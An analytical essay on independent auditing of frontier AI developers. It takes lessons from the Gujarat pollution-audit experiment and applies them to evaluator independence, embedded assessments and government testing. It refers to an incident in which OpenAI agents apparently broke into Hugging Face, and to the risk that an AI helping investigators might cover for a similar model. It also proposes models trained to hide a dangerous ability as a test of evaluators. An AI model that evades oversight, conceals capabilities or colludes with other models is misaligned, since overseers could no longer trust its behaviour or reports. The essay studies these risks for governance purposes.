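Since 1996, the more polluting plants in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Under the original system, each plant hired an audit firm. The firm's staff had to visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure air and water pollution, and report to the plant and the state regulator. Audit teams had to be recertified every two years, and no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row. A plant that failed to submit an audit could lose its water and electricity.

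*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that the regulator learned very little from these audits. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost roughly 40,000. Some reports sold for as little as 10,000 rupees, about $200. At those prices, many auditors can't have taken all the readings they reported. The regulator suspected this and hardly looked at the reports.

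The researchers had engineers from independent colleges repeat the auditors' readings. The legal limit for soot and dust from boilers was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. The auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the limit. They placed 73% of all plants between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, a range low enough to pass but not so low as to look suspicious. The engineers found only 19% of plants in that range and 59% over the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant meeting the standard.

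### Four changes at once

The researchers and the regulator then put about half of 473 plants, chosen at random, under new rules for two years.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | A random draw |
| Who paid | The plant, at a price it negotiated | A central fund, at a flat 45,000 rupees |
| Who checked the readings | Almost nobody | Engineers repeated a random 20%, unannounced |
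| Pay for accuracy | None | From the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees |

Auditors working under the new rules were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules, so better auditors can't explain the improvement. Some false reporting continued, since auditors still put 39% of the soot readings just below the limit, compared with 14% for the engineers.

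The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the usual spread between readings. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Those plants had the most reason to respond to truthful audits, because the regulator mainly threatened severe polluters. It threatened to close the plant or cut off its power in over 70% of cases where its inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where they found less than one and a half times the limit.

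The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began, so the new pay probably helped. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. An auditor whom nobody checks can take a higher fee without reporting more accurately, and checks help less if plants can still hire auditors known to be lenient. They estimated that the new rules cost about $1,300 a plant and brought benefits of about $7,300, though they call these figures tentative. The experiment also lasted only two years, and the engineers might eventually have begun to collude with the auditors. The regulator adopted random assignment in 2015, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

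### Why a lottery doesn't suit a few developers

In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, the same team (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) also tested whether the regulator should inspect more. They doubled the inspection rate at some plants and chose the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly. The regulator already visited the plants it expected to be dirtiest up to ten times a year, and half of all plants less than once a year, so the random visits found fewer extreme polluters. The researchers estimated from a model that inspections the regulator chose itself reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

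The two experiments used random selection for different purposes. Choosing the auditor at random removes the auditor's tie to the client, but choosing whom to inspect at random ignores what the authority already knows.

Tax authorities accept that loss because random audits let them estimate how many returns are wrong. If one in five of 100 million returns is wrong, a random sample of 1,000 will usually put the error rate within about 2.5 percentage points of the truth. The authority could never examine every return anyway, and the chance of an audit gives every taxpayer a reason to be careful.

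Suppose instead that the leading AI developers make 20 determinations a year and four are wrong. An authority that audits two at random has a 63% chance of picking only correct ones. It would learn almost nothing about the error rate, and one of the errors it missed might concern a weapon. With so few determinations, it should audit all of them.

Random sampling is still useful inside each company. A developer may hold millions of records of tests and internal agent work, far more than anyone can read. If 2% of the records contain a fault, an auditor who reads 150 at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one. The auditor has to draw the sample from a complete list, or the developer could leave out unfavorable runs.

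Auditors should spend the rest of their time where they expect trouble, such as models close to a threshold and large updates like Google's Deep Think. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 proposal, similarly combines periodic deep assessments with extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident. Automated monitoring would run between them, and a finding would lapse once the facts behind it change.

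### Who hires the AI auditor?

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors disclose their financial ties and that standard contracts be used to stop developers from shopping for a lenient auditor. It also recommends a waiting period for people who move between developers and auditors. It says only that alternatives to payment by the audited company need urgent exploration. Many of its contributors work for organisations that could carry out such audits, so they have an interest in the idea's adoption, but also more experience of auditing than most people.

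More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter to developers. They want evaluators to keep full editorial control, have no other significant business with the developer, and accept no payment that depends on what they find. These conditions are sensible but weaker than the Gujarat reform, because the developer could still choose the evaluator, and an evaluator on a flat fee still wants to be invited to evaluate the next model.

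An authority could come closer to the Gujarat rules by charging every developer a levy and using it to hire and assign auditors. Choosing them at random would add little, because that needs a large pool, and Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year. If only three organisations can test a model for biological risks, and one of them has just hired from the developer, only two are left to choose from. In a small field, an auditor's concern for its reputation may partly make up for this by encouraging honest reporting. Duflo and colleagues note that auditors have better incentives in concentrated markets, but add that recent American history shows reputation isn't enough without oversight.

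### Repeating the test or reading the paperwork

An independent auditor may still read only what the developer wrote. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the leading developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, describes several kinds of outside check, which find different errors.

| What the assessor does | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews the argument | A conclusion that doesn't follow from the results | Results that are wrong |
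| Reviews the test design | A test that measures the wrong thing | Mistakes in running the test |
| Repeats the developer's test | Coding errors and false scores | An ability that the test can't reveal |
| Runs tests of its own | Weak elicitation by the developer | Whatever its own testers also fail to elicit |

In Gujarat, the engineers exposed the false readings by measuring the same pollutants in the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. Reading the reports would have achieved little, because any single report of a plant just under the limit looked normal.

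Repeating a test exactly reveals less about an AI model than about a chimney's emissions, because a model may show an ability only when tested with the right tools. Suppose a developer uses a poor scaffold to test whether a model can break into a system, and all 100 attempts fail. An auditor who repeats the test with the same scaffold will probably also see 100 failures and confirm the result. If the auditor uses a better scaffold and succeeds six times, the developer's rating may have to change.

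Paper reviews catch some mistakes. METR found the flaws in Anthropic's staff survey largely by examining how the company had worded the questions and followed up on the answers. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a biology test that might measure general microbiology knowledge instead of the ability to make a weapon. It also says that assessors who repeat tests usually concentrate on results that are surprising, critical for safety or close to a threshold, which is a good use of limited time. But in the Forum's account, developers decide when to involve outsiders and how deeply, so a developer could ask for a review of its argument when its tests were the weak point.

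*Frontier AI Auditing* grades audits by how far the auditor has to trust the company. At the first of its four assurance levels, which corresponds to the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mostly draw conclusions only about a particular system. At the second, they see more private information and examine the whole company, including models that it uses only internally. Only at the fourth could they rule out serious deception by the company. The paper recommends the first level for all frontier developers and the second, in the near term, for the most advanced. The top two levels aren't yet feasible, so even a good AI audit is currently much better at correcting honest mistakes than at detecting determined deception.

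### Six days inside OpenAI

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI let outsiders into its offices to examine what its agents had done. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, produced METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They spent six days on the premises in total and took no payment from OpenAI, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. METR says in its redaction statement, reproduced by the blog beSpacific (2026), that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report points out.

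These are good conditions for a quick inquiry, but *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) notes that OpenAI defined the incident period as 7 to 13 July. The team focused mostly on that week. An auditor who keeps to dates the company chose may miss an earlier warning. The inquiry was also about how the agents behaved and worked together, a different question from whether the unreleased model was Critical.

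METR has since said that a thorough investigation would require outsiders to run all the models involved, read complete transcripts and interview staff, which could take weeks or months, The Decoder reports. The August team also relied on OpenAI's models to help with its investigation, using an estimated $400,000 in credits, according to *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* (Perrigo, 2026). The team warned that relying on AI could weaken its findings. A model might overlook evidence against a similar model, whether because of a shared blind spot or for a worse reason.

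Outside testers used to see most models only shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing this late could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. In September 2026, leading developers committed to embedded evaluators, outsiders with access much like an employee's. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that these evaluators work continuously and publish detailed reports at least every quarter. They would first assess the monitoring of internal agents, the security controls on those agents, and the models' alignment.

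All of this matters for loss of control, but none of it checks whether a risk rating is correct. OpenAI's embedded assessors will likewise look at alignment, safeguards and monitoring. They could find no problems with any of the three even if the company had put a model's biological abilities in the wrong category. To correct a rating, they would also need the Capabilities Report, the results of abandoned tests, and the Safety Advisory Group's reasons. Martino Lena argues that developers should have to disclose choices such as when they stopped testing and what they counted as a conclusive result, but nobody currently requires them to.

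Evaluators who spend months inside a company may also grow too close to it. Duflo and colleagues cite Bazerman and others, who suggested that auditors deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. The improvement among auditors in Gujarat suggests that incentives can overcome at least some of this bias, though these auditors spent only about three days a year at each plant. Duflo and colleagues still favour longer assignments where auditors need time to learn how a client works, as AI evaluators surely do. A developer could keep the same evaluation organisation for several years but change the individuals.

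### Can employees talk to the evaluators?

An embedded evaluator learns much from conversation, because staff know which test failed oddly or which result worried a colleague. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 raised doubts about how freely staff can talk. According to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company accused Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

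The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The public evidence doesn't settle which account is right. The researchers may have broken reasonable OpenAI rules, since an evaluator's right to see something doesn't entitle every employee to send it however they choose. But even if the dismissals were justified, they could make audits less useful. Employees who aren't sure what they're allowed to share will probably answer only the question asked, and an evaluator can't ask about a test that nobody has mentioned.

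Developers could reduce this problem by agreeing with evaluators beforehand on what staff may share and through which channel, and by letting staff use that channel without a manager's approval. California's whistleblower law may not help, because METR is neither the Attorney General nor a federal authority.

### Who checks the auditor, and who acts on the report?

The Gujarat auditors knew that someone might repeat their measurements, a risk that AI auditors mostly don't face. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American body that has overseen public companies' auditors since the 2002 reforms. It would be a non-profit that could revoke an auditor's accreditation under government-approved standards.

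Such a body would need a way to tell good auditors from bad ones, and AI has no equivalent of the engineers' soot reading. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical answer by Rahman (2012), in which an employer secretly changes something and sees whether the person monitoring it reports the change. An AI authority could train a model to have a known dangerous ability and to hide it, then give it to evaluators along with several harmless models. If evaluators missed the dangerous one, their clean reports would deserve less trust, whether they were lenient or not skilled enough. Paying evaluators by their score on all the models would avoid rewarding those who call every model dangerous.

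Somebody then has to act on what the auditors find. The dirtiest plants in Gujarat cleaned up because the regulator was known to punish extreme polluters. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes giving the full report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, with a summary for the public. A developer could easily ignore a report that only its own executives had read. An authority could require the auditor to send it the full report when the company receives it. If the auditor and the developer disagreed, the authority could apply the higher risk rating until they resolved the matter. The AI Evaluator Forum's signatories also want evaluators to be free to publish disagreements with each other and with company staff. This would help with borderline models, where a split among experts may be the most informative result.

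### What governments require, and what they plan

Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028, the first that any US state has mandated, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). A yearly audit can check whether a developer follows its own procedures, but it will often come too late to correct the rating of a particular model, because a developer can release several models in a year. In 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra within about seven months.

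The EU's AI Office has started with information requests. The first, in August, included extra questions for developers whose models carry systemic risk, according to Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such companies. The office has also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers, and for businesses that build on the models. A request for documents can reveal a missing test or a contradiction, but only if officials know what to ask for, and reports through the other channels may help them decide.

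The office is now considering how outsiders should examine the models themselves. In June, the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to discuss the independence and qualifications of evaluators whom developers hire. The European Commission's *Call for participants* for a January 2027 workshop on embedded evaluation covers whether evaluators should see internal-only models and incident records, who should settle disputes about scope, and how long a developer may delay publication. It also mentions rotation and cooling-off periods, but its list of questions omits who should choose and pay the evaluators, which mattered so much in Gujarat. Martino Lena reports that Hungary has proposed placing the EU's own safety teams inside the companies, which would settle that question.

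Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (December 2026) calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release, in addition to the developer's own tests and independent assessments. Government testers don't depend on the developer for their next contract, and they may have classified knowledge about weapons that neither the developer nor a private auditor can get. A legal mandate would also let them test a model without the developer's invitation.

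Government testers can face political pressure, and the American testing centre has already lost some of its independence. A government that wants its country's developers to beat foreign rivals could, like the developers themselves, prefer a low risk rating. Testing before release would also miss models that a developer uses only internally, unless the law covered them.

### The case against heavy auditing

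The Frontier Model Forum says that only a few outside organisations can assess frontier models rigorously and securely, and its members would otherwise want many of the same specialists for their own safety teams. An audit by people who don't know how to elicit a dangerous ability could be worse than none. The shortage is a good reason to expand auditing slowly, but there are few determinations to audit. Auditors could concentrate on the few models near a threshold and give the clearly weaker ones a short review.

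Every outsider with access to a model is another person a thief could bribe or hack. Developers therefore have a strong argument for limiting access, since a stolen model could do more damage than a wrong rating. Auditors can reduce the risk by working on the developer's premises and computers, and by letting only part of the team see the most sensitive material. GovAI argues that embedding assessors with the developer allows deeper access under stronger security controls. Companies already show secrets to financial auditors and security testers, though few of those secrets are as dangerous as a frontier model.

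Delay probably costs developers more than the auditors' fees. Twenty auditors at $500,000 a year each would cost $10 million. If a month's delay costs the developer $100 million, as in the earlier example, a year's fees equal the cost of about three days' delay. Auditors should therefore start during training, so that only a disputed rating holds up the release. Hard cases would still be delayed, but those are the cases where waiting is most likely to be worthwhile.

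The most serious objection is that an audit can give false assurance. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the developer's decisions. Apollo hopes to do this work itself, so it has no reason to exaggerate the problem.

Suppose one in ten models that developers rate below a threshold is actually above it. A lenient auditor approves every correct rating and 90% of the wrong ones. About 9.1% of the models this auditor approves are wrongly rated, so the approval is almost worthless. An auditor who also approves every correct rating but catches 80% of the wrong ones reduces the figure to about 2.2%. Both could issue the same certificate, and customers or ministers who became less cautious after seeing the lenient auditor's would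 be worse off than with no audit.

Auditors can limit this damage by publishing what they could see, which tests they ran themselves and when their finding expires. Tests with planted models would help more, because they would show the public roughly how many wrong ratings each auditor misses.
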